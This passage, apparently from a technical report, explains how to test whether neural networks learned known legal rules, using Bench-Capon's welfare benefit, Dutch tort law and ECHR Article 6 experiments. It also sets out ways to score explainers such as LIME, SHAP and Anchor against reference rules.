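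An evaluator can make the test harder by keeping the inputs of a real dataset and replacing only the labels, as with the artificial rules for the credit dataset. The inputs keep their real correlations, and the evaluator still knows the rule. For a welfare office, the evaluator could apply the six conditions to the ages, savings and distances in past claims. This would test an explainer on combinations of facts that claimants actually have, but not on officials' mistakes or disputed terms, because the labels would follow the written rules exactly.

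## Testing whether the model has learned the rules

Before scoring explanations against reference rules, an evaluator needs evidence that the model follows those rules. High accuracy is not enough, because Bench-Capon's welfare networks were highly accurate but missed two of the six conditions.

### How four conditions can give 99% accuracy

Bench-Capon trained three networks, with one, two and three hidden layers (the layers between the inputs and the output). The training set had 2,400 claims with 64 inputs each, of which 12 affected the outcome and 52 were noise. Half the claims met all six conditions. The other 1,200 fell into six groups of 200, and every claim in a group failed the same chosen condition. A program filled in the remaining inputs at random, so most refused claims failed several conditions.

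On 2,000 new claims of the same kind, the networks scored 99.25%, 98.90% and 98.75%. Bench-Capon then made claims that met every condition except possibly the one on age, and varied the age from 0 to 100 in steps of five. The output should have jumped from 0 to 1 at 60 for women and 65 for men. The networks with one and two hidden layers gave an output close to 1 even for very low ages, regardless of sex. The output of the network with three hidden layers, the least accurate of the three, depended somewhat on age, but the network accepted people who were far too young and its age limits for men and women were 15 years apart instead of five. When Bench-Capon varied distance and patient type, the output of all three networks stayed close to 1.

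Bench-Capon explained the high scores by counting the refusals that a network would get right if it knew only some of the conditions and assumed that claimants met the rest. A network that knows only the spouse condition catches the 200 claims in that group. About half of the other 1,000 also fail the spouse condition by chance, so it catches 500 of those too. If it knows k conditions, a claim from another group escapes only by meeting all k of them by chance:

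refusals missed = 200 × (6 − k) / 2ᵏ

| Conditions known | Refused claims caught, out of 1,200 | Accuracy on all 2,400 claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 79.2% |
| 2 | 1,000 | 91.7% |
| 3 | 1,125 | 96.9% |
| 4 | 1,175 | 99.0% |

In the last column, all 1,200 eligible claims count as correct, because a network of this kind accepts everyone who meets the conditions. Bench-Capon gives the final figure as 98.95%, very close to what the networks achieved.

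The assumption that claimants fail each condition half the time is conservative. With the input ranges Steging and colleagues used to repeat the experiment, 81% of random claimants fail the contributions condition and 70% fail the capital limit. Only 1.4% meet all four conditions that don't involve age or distance. A network that applied only those four would misclassify about 6 claims in 2,400 and score 99.8%.

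In Bench-Capon's next test set, each refused claim failed only one condition, and accuracy dropped to 72.25%, 76.67% and 74.33%. If half the claims were eligible, a network that knew four of the six conditions perfectly would have scored 83.3%, because it would accept every eligible claim and correctly refuse four of the six groups of ineligible ones. The networks must therefore have made other mistakes besides ignoring age and distance.

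Training on claims of this second kind helped. The network with three hidden layers never got much above 80%, but the other two did well on both tests:

| Network | Ordinary test, before and after | Single-failure test, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 99.25%, 99.25% | 72.25%, 97.91% |
| Two hidden layers | 98.90%, 99.00% | 76.67%, 98.08% |

The first network's ordinary score did not change, although it now decided claims quite differently. It correctly set the age limits for men and women five years apart, but at the wrong ages, accepting women from 45 and men from 50. It also responded to distance and patient type, with some errors around 40 miles.

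### A test set for each condition

Steging and colleagues turned Bench-Capon's checks into a general method. They compare it to unit testing in software, where a programmer tests one component at a time on inputs with known answers. The method had three steps in 2021, and they listed retraining as a fourth in 2023.

1. **Measure accuracy on ordinary test cases.** Continue if it is good enough for the application.
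2. **Build a dedicated test set for each condition.** In these cases, every other condition holds and only the inputs to the tested condition decide the answer.
3. **Run the model on each set.** Record its accuracy, and compare its outputs with the right ones to see where they go wrong.
4. **Retrain if necessary.** Make tailored training cases that concentrate on what the model missed, then repeat the tests.

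The second step works because the welfare rule is a conjunction. If a claimant meets the first five conditions, the whole rule reduces to the sixth:

Eligible(x) ⇔ C6(x)

The model can no longer reach the right answer by noticing that the claimant has too much capital.

Conditions that share an input need more care to test. In the Dutch tort law formula, violation of a statute affects both c3 and c5, so a test set for c3 must leave out the cases in which c5 fails.

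To test the age condition, Steging and colleagues combined ages in multiples of five with both sexes. Each combination appears 1,000 times with different values for the other inputs, for a total of 40,000 claims. A second set of the same size combines distance and patient type in the same way. The correct answer is "eligible" for 42.5% of the age set and 50% of the distance set, so a network that accepted everyone would get those scores. An evaluator should calculate these baselines before interpreting a result.

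A dedicated test set, like an ordinary one, can hide a mistake. The size of the age set and its share of eligible claims are consistent with ages from 5 to 100 in steps of five, which gives 40 combinations of age and sex. A network that applied the women's limit of 60 to everyone would be wrong only about men aged 60, and would score 97.5%. In a summary of their welfare experiments, Steging and colleagues report that tailored training raised accuracy on the age condition from 63.24% to 97.66%. This score alone would not show that the networks had learned that the limit differs for men and women. The plots of their outputs are better evidence, because the curves for the two sexes closely resemble the correct ones. A smaller test set with only claimants aged 60 to 64 would test this directly.

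The method needs only a model's answers, so it does not depend on how the model works. Steging, Renooij and Verheij later generated reasoning tests with known answers for language models (*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models*, 2025).

### The welfare experiment repeated

Steging and colleagues repeated the 1993 experiment with modern software, first with 2,400 training claims and then with 50,000. They trained and tested each kind of network 50 times. The table gives the average accuracy of the networks with one hidden layer.

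| Training claims | Ordinary test | Single-failure test | Age and sex | Distance and patient type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary | 98.97% | 72.39% | 52.14% | 50.05% |
| 2,400 single-failure | 96.13% | 90.51% | 86.40% | 85.77% |
| 50,000 ordinary | 99.80% | 80.98% | 60.22% | 64.44% |
| 50,000 single-failure | 99.64% | 98.53% | 98.51% | 97.17% |

The networks in the first row were about 99% accurate but did no better than chance on the tests dedicated to distance and patient type. Training on twenty times as much ordinary data raised the scores on those tests to only 60% to 67% across the three network designs.

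The kind of training data mattered more than the amount. Networks trained on 2,400 single-failure claims did far better on the dedicated sets than networks trained on 50,000 ordinary ones, but worse on the ordinary test (96.13% against 99.80%). Someone who chose between them by accuracy on the ordinary test would pick the networks whose reasoning was less sound.

This is probably because ordinary training data contain very few claims from which a network could learn the distance condition. The clearest examples are claims refused only because of distance. With the published input ranges, a claimant in the distance group has about a 0.5% chance of meeting the other five conditions, so there would be roughly one such claim in the ordinary set of 2,400 and 22 in the set of 50,000. The single-failure sets contain 200 and about 4,170 such claims.

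A simpler version of the benefit supports this explanation. Steging and colleagues kept only the age and distance conditions and removed the noise. Networks with two hidden layers, trained on 50,000 ordinary claims, then scored 99.88% on the age set and 98.14% on the distance set, so they were evidently able to represent both conditions. About 4,800 of their training claims would have failed on distance alone, which probably helped them learn that condition, although removing the noise may have helped too.

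These results also determine which explanations an evaluator can score, because C6 is not a useful reference for testing an explainer on a network in the first row.

Other kinds of model missed different conditions. Steging and colleagues describe earlier work on the same benefit with HeRo, a program that learns rules with exceptions. Its rules were highly accurate but included no condition on contributions. Researchers on another project searched for association rules, which record values that often occur together. They had trouble with distance and patient type even after they had removed the noise and grouped ages by the correct limits. An evaluator therefore can't assume that different kinds of model will miss the same conditions.

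### Dutch tort law with 500 training cases

For Dutch tort law, Steging and colleagues first trained networks on sets of 5,000 cases that covered all 1,024 possibilities, with repeats. Networks with one and two hidden layers then answered every case correctly. But a simple table of answers could also do this with so few possible cases, so the researchers also trained networks on 500 cases that covered about 35% of the possibilities.

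| Hidden layers | Ordinary test | All 1,024 cases | Unlawfulness set | Imputability set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.45% | 97.24% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| Two | 99.03% | 98.27% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| Three | 98.23% | 96.83% | 92.96% | 91.45% |

In 16 of the 128 cases in the Imputability set, there is no duty to repair because the person is not answerable for the act. A network that ignored this condition and always predicted a duty would score 87.5%, so an accuracy of 91% is poor.

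Steging and colleagues also report the average output of the networks with three hidden layers on the 16 cases without a duty. It should be 0 and was 0.875. They conclude that the networks got 87.5% of these cases wrong, which would be 14 of the 16. Even with all the other cases right, accuracy would then be:

(112 + 2) / 128 = 89.1%

This is below the 91.45% they report for the same networks and the range of 91% to 94% for all three designs. The difference between an average output and an error rate cannot explain the gap, even though outputs can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. If outputs above 0.5 count as "duty", at least three-quarters of the outputs must be above 0.5 for the average to reach 0.875, and accuracy could then be no higher than 90.6%.

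The figures for the Unlawfulness set conflict in the other direction. The average output on cases without a duty was 0.018, which would imply an accuracy of at least 98.8%, but the reported accuracy was 92.96%.

The accuracy figures still support the conclusion that the networks learned imputability badly, though most of them learned something about it. This is weaker than the paper's conclusion that they "largely ignored" it. If the networks made all their mistakes on cases without a duty, as their average output of 1 on the other cases suggests, they got between 45% and 70% of the 16 cases wrong, depending on the design.

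The training data are again a likely reason. Half of the 500 training cases had no duty to repair, and the researchers drew these from 912 possibilities. Only 16 of the 912 fail on answerability alone, so a training set would contain about four of them. It would contain about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone, and the networks did somewhat better on that condition.

### The right to a fair trial with imperfect data

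Steging and colleagues tried the full method on Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights. They generated artificial cases from the experts' structure of 32 facts and five issues, with a verdict of "violation" when all five issues were true. They scored the networks by the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which depends on the counts of true and false positives (TP, FP) and true and false negatives (TN, FN):

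MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Steging and colleagues multiply the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) by 100, so a perfect model scores 100 and guessing scores about 0. A high MCC is harder to achieve than high accuracy when one answer is much more common. A tort law network that got all 112 duty cases right but only 5 of the 16 other cases would have an accuracy of 91.4% and an MCC of 53.

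The first networks learned from 5,000 cases. The cases without a violation usually had several false issues. The tailored training set was the same size, but each case without a violation had exactly one false issue. The scores are averages over 100 runs.

| Test set | Original training | Tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Issue 1 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.00 |
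| Issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.00 |
| Issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The original networks had weak scores only on Issues 3 and 5, which have the most complicated rules. Issue 1 depends on a single fact, and Issues 2 and 4 each require three facts to be true. Tailored training improved the scores on Issues 3 and 5 without the small loss of ordinary accuracy seen in the welfare experiment.

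Steging and colleagues then made the training data worse in three ways, while keeping the test data clean.

- **Less data.** They used between 10 and 40,000 training cases. More data improved the scores on every test set, and tailoring helped most when there were few cases, as there usually are in legal research.
- **Inconsistent data.** They reversed a percentage of the facts and left the verdicts unchanged. Tailored networks did better on ordinary cases when fewer than about 30% of the facts were wrong, and on the dedicated sets up to about 40%. With more errors than that, both kinds of network fell to the level of guessing or below.
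- **Missing data.** They replaced a percentage of the facts with 0.5, halfway between "no" and "yes". Tailored networks did better at every level until all the facts were missing.

Tailoring helps only when the amount of inconsistency is realistic, although Steging and colleagues say it helps "regardless of the amount of inconsistency". A level of 30% is unrealistic because it makes about ten of the 32 facts in each case wrong. Steging and colleagues also acknowledge that real errors and gaps would not be random. A court is more likely to leave out irrelevant facts than decisive ones, and a change in the law would alter verdicts rather than facts.

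The method's first step is to check accuracy and continue only if it is high. These experiments did not apply that restriction, and tailoring also improved networks that performed poorly. A developer who wants to repair a model can therefore start testing individual conditions before its accuracy is high.

Tailored cases are easy to generate from a complete set of rules, but Steging and colleagues point out that a program that applied those rules would do better than any of their networks. In practice, testing with tailored cases is more useful when experts know some of the conditions and expect a model to learn the rest from data.

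### Finding unlearned rules in chemistry

Molecules are harder to test this way, because a chemist often cannot change one feature of a molecule without changing others. *Pricing Symbolic Rules by What GNNs Leave Unlearned* (2026) uses a different check. It trains a graph neural network (GNN), which treats a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, first on data alone and then again with a known rule added. If the predictions improve, the first network had not fully learned the rule's content.

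On ZINC, a standard collection of molecules, adding a term about rings of atoms reduced the average error by 38%, from 0.1911 to 0.1181. The network had therefore not learned some useful information about rings.

The candidate rules in this work came from networks trained on half the data, which were weaker than those trained on all of it. A network trained on all the data might already have learned a rule that the weaker ones missed, so the paper measures every gain on networks trained on the full data. Evaluators should likewise run dedicated test sets on the exact model whose explanations are being tested, because a version trained on more or different data may have learned other conditions.

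A lack of improvement is harder to interpret, because the network may have already learned the rule, or the rule may be irrelevant to the property the network predicts.

### What LIME and SHAP showed about the same networks

Explainers cannot always replace testing the model, even though they are supposed to reveal what it has learned. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, the LIME and SHAP charts for the 84-year-old woman reflected the network's trouble with distance and patient type, but the SHAP values averaged over 500 claims did not. The averages marked both inputs as important, although the network combined them incorrectly.

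A small example shows why an average can't reveal such a mistake. Take claims that meet the other five conditions, and call a distance "near" if it is less than 50 miles and "far" otherwise. One network follows the rule and the other applies it backwards:

| Claim | Network that follows the rule | Network that reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| In-patient, near | 1 | 0 |
| In-patient, far | 0 | 1 |
| Out-patient, near | 0 | 1 |
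| Out-patient, far | 1 | 0 |

If the four kinds of claim are equally common, the average output of each network is 0.5. Knowing only the distance or only the patient type leaves the expected output at 0.5, and knowing both moves it to 0 or 1. SHAP divides this change of 0.5 equally between the two inputs, so each gets a value of 0.25 or −0.25 in every claim. The average size is 0.25 for both inputs in both networks, so a chart of these averages would look the same for each network. But on a dedicated test set, the first network would score 100% and the second 0%.

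Bench-Capon had a similar problem in 1993 with a network trained in reverse, from outcomes to inputs. An output far from 0.5 meant that the corresponding input was associated with eligibility. The value for spouse was 0.995, but two of the noise inputs, at 0.776 and 0.720, were further from 0.5 than sex, at 0.354. Distance and patient type were at 0.56 and 0.409. Bench-Capon noted that the technique could not be expected to detect these two, since either can take any value in an eligible claim as long as the combination of the two is right.

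In the Article 6 experiments, SHAP agreed better with the dedicated tests. Steging and colleagues found that the original networks used all 32 facts. After tailored training, the facts behind Issues 3 and 5 had more influence, and the scores on those two issues rose. The SHAP chart helped describe the change, but the test scores established that the new networks reasoned better. Steging and colleagues likewise say that such explainers can show which facts a network used but can't guarantee that it used them soundly.

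### What dedicated sets can miss

Dedicated test sets cover only the conditions that someone has thought of. Bench-Capon could tell that the networks had missed two conditions because he knew the rules in advance. Otherwise, the four conditions the networks had found might have seemed to be the only ones.

An evaluator who has a complete list of rules may still test too few of them. Steging and colleagues report separate results for two of the six welfare conditions. Their networks with one hidden layer, trained on 2,400 ordinary claims, misclassified 27.6% of the claims in the single-failure test. Refusals for age or distance make up only 16.7% of that test, so errors on other claims must account for at least 10.9% of it. Separate test sets for the other four conditions could have shown where those errors occurred.

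A model may also have learned a condition that is not in the rules. The noise inputs in the welfare datasets vary at random, so a network that relied on one of them would lose accuracy, but an evaluator could not identify the cause from the score alone. To test for such a condition, the evaluator can change the inputs that should be irrelevant, one at a time, and check that the decision stays the same.

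Some test cases may never occur in practice. The age set includes five-year-olds who have paid four years of contributions and have a spouse in hospital. Mistakes about such cases would do no harm in a welfare office, and including them in a test can make a network look better than it is. Bench-Capon found limits of 45 for women and 50 for men after retraining. On ages from 5 to 100 in steps of five, a network with those limits would be wrong about 6 of the 40 combinations of age and sex and score 85%. On ages from 50 to 75, it would accept everyone and score 58%. Evaluators should report results for the range of real claimants as well as for the full range.

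Bench-Capon suspected that real claims would be closer to the single-failure set than to the ordinary one. People who obviously don't qualify are unlikely to apply, so most refused claimants would fail on one or two conditions, often narrowly. If so, the original networks would have decided about three-quarters of claims correctly in a welfare office, rather than 99%. Bench-Capon did not think this argument was conclusive, because it assumes that claimants understand the conditions.

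Test cases are also only a sample. Someone can run a model on all 1,024 tort law cases, but the 12 relevant welfare inputs alone allow more than 50 billion combinations. Formal verification, which tries to prove that a network obeys a rule for every possible input, is an alternative. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) also defines two properties of a set of rules that an evaluator can check before testing any model:

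- The set is consistent if some network could obey all the rules at once. "Accept everyone over 80" and "refuse everyone with more than £3,000" are inconsistent, because no network can obey both for a woman of 84 with £5,000.
- The set is exhaustive if the rules never allow more than one output for the same input. "Refuse everyone under 60" is not exhaustive by itself, because it leaves open what to do with everyone else.

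Every model will fail some test if the rules are inconsistent. If the rules are not exhaustive, two models can pass every test and still give different outputs for the same claim.

Tailored training also means that the rules used to shape the training data are no longer an independent test. *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalisation in Behavioural Learning* (2023) examined this problem in language processing, where test suites target particular abilities, such as handling negation. Training on cases from a suite greatly improved results for the abilities covered in training. But performance on other abilities and on ordinary text could get worse, and some models learned ways to pass the tests that failed catastrophically on ordinary text.

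An evaluator can guard against this by holding back one condition. For the welfare benefit, the tailored data could include single failures of five conditions but not the sixth. If the score on the sixth condition also rises, the training has improved the model's performance beyond the cases it targeted. The evaluator should also repeat the ordinary test, as Steging and colleagues did.

Holding back a condition does not protect against a mistake in the rules. If the reference set the capital limit at £300 instead of £3,000, retraining would teach the network the wrong limit, and the network would pass a dedicated test built from the same reference. Only evidence from outside the rules, such as past decisions or a new expert opinion, could reveal the error.

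## Scoring an explanation against the rules

Once tests show that a network follows the reference rules, an evaluator can score explanations of its decisions. The calculation depends on whether the explanation is a set of inputs, a list of importance values, a rule or a set of examples.

Suppose a 62-year-old woman claims Bench-Capon's welfare benefit. She has paid all five contributions and meets every condition except C6, because her husband is an in-patient at a hospital 80 miles away. The network correctly refuses her claim. An explainer attributes the refusal to the distance, spouse and resources inputs.

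### Counting the right inputs

Two inputs, distance and patient type, caused the refusal. Let E be the set of inputs in the explanation, R the set in the reference, and |E| the number of inputs in E.

- Precision = |E ∩ R| / |E|. This is the share of the named inputs that are right.
- Recall = |E ∩ R| / |R|. This is the share of the right inputs that the explanation names.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). This is high only if precision and recall are both high.
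- Overlap = |E ∩ R| / |E ∪ R|. This is the share of all inputs in either set that appear in both.

DFKI also lists the symmetric difference, which counts the inputs that appear in only one of the two sets.

| Score | Against the 2 inputs that caused the refusal | Against all 12 inputs in the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1/3 | 1 |
| Recall | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| F1 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Overlap | 0.25 | 0.25 |
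| Symmetric difference | 3 | 9 |

F1 and overlap are the same in both columns, although the errors differ. Scored against the two inputs, the explanation includes two false reasons and leaves out patient type. Scored against all 12, it includes no false reasons but leaves out nine inputs. An evaluator should therefore report precision and recall as well as F1.

US credit law has requirements that resemble precision and recall. When a lender refuses credit, its notice must give the principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* quotes the official interpretation of the rules, which allows the lender to cite only factors it actually scored (precision) and forbids it to leave out a principal reason (recall).

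### Different references for awards and refusals

Only the column for two inputs is a fair test of this explanation. The woman is the patient's spouse and her capital is low enough, so neither fact is a reason to refuse her. Marques-Silva (2023), in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods*, gives definitions that an evaluator can use to work out the right reference for each decision. A set of inputs X is sufficient if fixing those inputs at their actual values v guarantees the output, whatever the other inputs are:

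for every x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then f(x) = f(v)

The reference is a sufficient set from which no input can be dropped. To find one, the evaluator starts with all the inputs and tries to remove each in turn, keeping only those whose removal would allow a different output. For the woman's refusal, this leaves distance and patient type.

If her husband becomes an out-patient at the same hospital, she meets all six conditions and should receive the benefit. Four of the five contributions are enough, so a minimal sufficient set leaves one out and has 11 inputs. Any of the five can be left out, which gives five equally good reference sets. In Marques-Silva's terms, each contribution is relevant, because it belongs to at least one of these sets, but not necessary, because it does not belong to all of them. The evaluator can score the explanation against each set and keep the best result.

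The right reference can also differ between awards. For the 84-year-old woman whose claim Steging and colleagues examined, sex is also unnecessary, so the minimal set has ten inputs. The full list of 12 inputs is suitable for judging a summary of the whole network, but not an explanation of one decision.

### What a random explanation would score

A score of 0.4 means little until the evaluator knows what a good explanation and a random one of the same length would get.

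| F1 score | Against 2 inputs | Against 12 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The explainer's three inputs | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Best possible three inputs | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Three random inputs from the 12, on average | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Three random inputs from all 64, on average | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Any three inputs score 0.40 when compared with all 12, so this comparison cannot separate a good choice from a bad one. When compared with only the two inputs that caused the refusal, the explanation scores twice the random average but half the possible maximum. A single claim is still weak evidence, because 45% of random choices of three inputs would include distance, patient type or both and score at least as well. The evaluator needs to average over many claims.

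The last row shows that the baseline depends on which inputs were available. The welfare data contain 52 noise inputs, and an explainer deserves some credit for avoiding them. But it could easily beat the 64-input baseline by naming inputs from the rules at random, so both baselines are worth reporting.

### Scoring importance values

Suppose the three inputs came from a feature attribution that gave distance 0.4, spouse 0.3, resources 0.2, patient type 0.1 and everything else zero. The evaluator can turn such a list into a set by keeping the k highest values, but the score depends on k:

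| k | Input added | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distance | 1 | 1/2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Spouse | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Resources | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Patient type | 1/2 | 1 | 0.67 |

Setting k to the size of the reference, here 2, treats all explainers alike and prevents anyone from choosing the most flattering cut afterwards.

Other scores use the values themselves. Changing either distance or patient type would reverse the refusal, so a reasonable reference gives each of them 0.5. With eⱼ for the explanation's values and gⱼ for the reference's, both adding up to 1, two of the scores that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues use are:

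similarity = Σ min(eⱼ, gⱼ) = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5

Kullback–Leibler divergence = Σ gⱼ ln(gⱼ / eⱼ) = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.92

Similarity is the amount of importance that the two lists place on the same inputs. The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when the explanation gives almost no importance to an input that matters. The formula would divide by zero if patient type had received zero, so Miró-Nicolau and colleagues add a small constant. Moving patient type's 0.1 to resources would give a divergence of about 3.2 with a constant of 0.001 and 11.3 with a constant of 10⁻¹⁰, so results are comparable only if they use the same constant.

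Both formulas need non-negative values, so evaluators often drop the signs first. An attribution that counted the 80 miles in the woman's favour would then score as well as one that counted them against her, so the evaluator has to check the direction separately.

Ranking scores ignore the size of the importance values. An explanation passes the pointing game if its highest-ranked input is in the reference, and this one passes because distance ranks first. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen reference input ranks above a randomly chosen other input. Among the 12 inputs in the rules, distance outranks all ten inputs outside the reference and patient type outranks eight of them, so AUC is 18/20 = 0.90. Including the 52 noise inputs, which all have zero importance, raises AUC to 122/124 = 0.98, although the ranking of the original 12 has not changed. A high AUC is therefore easy to get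 when most inputs are obviously irrelevant.

A low score can also mean that the explainer measures something different from the reference. Marques-Silva gives a function of four yes/no inputs that outputs 1 only if x₄ = 1 and exactly two of the other three inputs are 1. When all four are 1, the first three make the output 0 whatever the value of x₄, so x₄ is irrelevant to the decision. Yet the exact Shapley values, which SHAP approximates, are 0.17 for x₄ and −0.12 for each of the others, so a top-1 cut would select the only irrelevant input.

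Marques-Silva concludes that nobody should use Shapley values where trust matters. The argument is a good one against using them to pick out sufficient reasons, but it does not show that they are wrong about everything, since x₄ does affect the output in other cases and Shapley values average over such cases. An evaluator who uses a sufficient set as the reference should expect some low scores even from an explainer that calculates Shapley values perfectly.

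### Scoring a rule

Another explainer gives a rule for the woman's case: "refused if the distance is 50 miles or more". The strictest test is logical equivalence, which requires the explanation's rule E and the reference R to agree on every possible input:

for every x: E(x) = R(x)

This rule fails. Among claimants who meet the other five conditions, it gives the right decision whenever the patient is an in-patient and the wrong one whenever the patient is an out-patient. If the two types are equally common, it agrees with the reference half the time.

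An evaluator who checks the rule only on available cases may get a very different impression. The table shows how many of the claimants who live at least 50 miles away should be refused, based on the input ranges that Steging and colleagues published.

| Claimants checked | Share who should be refused |
|---|---|
| Random claimants | 99.7% |
| Claimants who meet the other five conditions | 50% |
| Those among them whose spouse is an in-patient | 100% |

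The 99.7% figure does not support the rule, because 99.7% of all random claimants fail at least one condition. The opposite rule, "refused if the distance is under 50 miles", would score just as well.

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019), in *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, showed how often this problem affects real explainers. They translated trained models into logical formulas so that a solver could search all possible inputs for a counterexample. One model classified animals, and it labelled a pit viper a reptile. Anchor, an explainer that tests rules on sampled cases, explained this with the rule "no hair, milk, teeth or fins". A toad also fits that rule, but the model classified it as an amphibian.

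Ignatiev and colleagues call an explanation optimistic if it is too general to guarantee the output, and pessimistic if it guarantees the output but contains a condition that isn't needed. A realistic explanation has neither fault. For the woman's refusal, "50 miles or more" is optimistic. "In-patient, 50 miles or more, and married to the patient" is pessimistic, because being the patient's spouse plays no part in the refusal. They tested LIME and Anchor on models for five datasets:

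| Dataset | Optimistic: LIME | Optimistic: Anchor | Realistic: LIME | Realistic: Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.3% | 80.5% | 30.8% | 17.9% |
| Online loans | 24.0% | 3.0% | 75.6% | 97.0% |
| Reoffending, North Carolina | 94.1% | 99.4% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Reoffending, COMPAS | 71.9% | 84.4% | 7.5% | 13.9% |
| German credit | 85.3% | 99.7% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Correct explanations can be much longer than those Anchor produces. On the German credit data, Anchor's rules averaged 2.2 conditions before Ignatiev and colleagues repaired or trimmed them, and 9.0 afterwards.

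The test may be too strict, because it counts inputs that could never occur, such as five-year-olds who have paid contributions. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and reports that later results were less negative on average when the test accounted for which combinations can occur. But the problem persisted in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025), where at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and a similar method, SIS, were sufficient for the neural networks tested.

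Some newer explainers avoid the problem by proving that each explanation is sufficient before they return it. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) compares two such methods with Anchors on classifiers that can decline to answer, and it measures only speed and length because the proof makes a fidelity test unnecessary. However, proving that an explanation is sufficient for the model's decision does not show that the decision follows the reference rules. If a network ignored patient type and refused everyone living 50 or more miles away, "50 miles or more" would be a provably sufficient explanation of an unsound decision.

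### Partial credit and near misses

An equivalence test only passes or fails a rule, so a rule with a limit of 51 miles instead of 50 fails just as a rule about hair colour does. Precision and recall can measure how wrong a rule is if the evaluator counts cases instead of inputs. Precision is then the share of cases covered by the explanation's rule that the reference also covers, and recall is the share of the reference's cases that the explanation's rule covers. In the example below, the reference is "in-patient and 50 miles or more", and the cases are all whole-mile distances from 0 to 100 for both patient types.

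| Rule for refusing | Precision | Recall | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-patient, 50 miles or more | 1 | 1 | None |
| In-patient, 55 miles or more | 1 | 0.90 | Misses 50 to 54 miles |
| In-patient, 45 miles or more | 0.91 | 1 | Adds 45 to 49 miles |
| 50 miles or more | 0.50 | 1 | Adds out-patients |
| In-patient | 0.50 | 1 | Adds everyone who lives nearby |

A rule with low precision is more general than the reference, and a rule with low recall misses some of the cases the reference covers. These errors have different consequences. An officer who relied on the 45-mile rule would wrongly refuse some people, while the 55-mile rule would leave a few correct refusals unexplained.

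These scores depend on which cases the evaluator counts. Steging and colleagues' test set for distance and patient type uses only distances in multiples of five, so a limit of 46 miles would get a perfect score. Možina's program learned a capital limit of 2,900 instead of 3,000, an error that affects only 1% of the amounts in the data. It would affect more people if many claimants had savings just under 3,000. The evaluator can allow for this by weighting cases by how common they are among real claimants.

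Partial credit may be too lenient when a condition depends on several inputs together. The explanation "distance, spouse, resources" has a recall of 1/2 because it names distance, but distance means nothing without patient type, as Steging and colleagues point out. A claimant who hears only that the distance was the problem can't tell whether 80 miles is too near or too far. The evaluator could instead give credit for a condition only when the explanation names all the inputs that the decision depends on, in which case this explanation would get nothing for C6. The lenient score seems reasonable for comparing explainers during development, and the strict one for explanations that claimants will read.

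A faithful explanation can score badly when inputs are correlated. Suppose the data also included the bus fare to the hospital, which rises with distance. A network might use the fare, which is not in the rules, and a faithful explanation would then lose marks for naming it. The evaluator can test whether the network uses the fare by changing it while holding the distance fixed. If the decision changes, the explainer was right to name the fare, and the error is in the network.

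If the experts who approved the rules accept the fare as a substitute, the evaluator can treat the two inputs as one group and give credit for either. A procedure for explaining credit refusals, developed by researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo, similarly combines several measures of credit history into one reason. Grouping is risky when the substitute is something the model should not use, such as a postcode that stands in for ethnicity, because the score would hide the model's use of it.

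### Scoring examples from the training data

Some explainers return past cases instead of inputs or rules. In an example from *AIDE* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2024), a classifier marks a text message as spam, and the explanation is the four training messages that most influenced this prediction.

In another paper, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, score such explanations by the share of examples that fall under the rule. For a rule with condition c, and an explanation E(t) of a case t that meets the condition:

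correctness = average over t of (number of examples in E(t) that meet c) / (number of examples in E(t))

If an explainer justified the woman's refusal with five past claims, and three came from spouses of in-patients at least 50 miles away, the explanation would score 3/5. A past claim counts even if its label breaks the rule, for instance because an official wrongly approved it, since it still shows that the rule's condition mattered.

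Nematov and colleagues relabelled text messages according to three invented rules, one of which made every French message spam. They first checked that the model had learned the rules, and its accuracy on the affected messages was 83% to 92%. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change without a given training example. With ten examples per explanation, they scored 0.82, while a variant called RIF scored only 0.3. RIF leaves out training examples that the model fits poorly, which included many of the messages that followed or broke the invented rules. However, RIF did best on a measure of how closely the examples resembled the case being explained.

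The random baseline here is the share of all training examples that meet the condition. If 30% of past claims came from distant in-patients' spouses, a score of 0.3 would be no better than chance. The formula also doesn't measure variety. The four messages in the spam example from *AIDE* were very similar, and four near-copies can all meet a condition while teaching the user little about where the rule stops applying.

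### Scores computed from the model

None of the scores so far requires running the model again. Sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity do, because they are measures of faithfulness. Let s(x) be the model's score for the output it gave. For a set of inputs R that an explanation selects:

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R kept)

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

Sufficiency measures how much of the score disappears when the model sees only the selected inputs, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness measures how much disappears when those inputs are removed, so higher is better. Infidelity applies to importance values φ:

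infidelity = average over changes I of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

Here φ·I is how far the score should fall after a change I, according to the importance values, and the term in square brackets is how far it actually falls. Lower is better, and 0 means every prediction was right.

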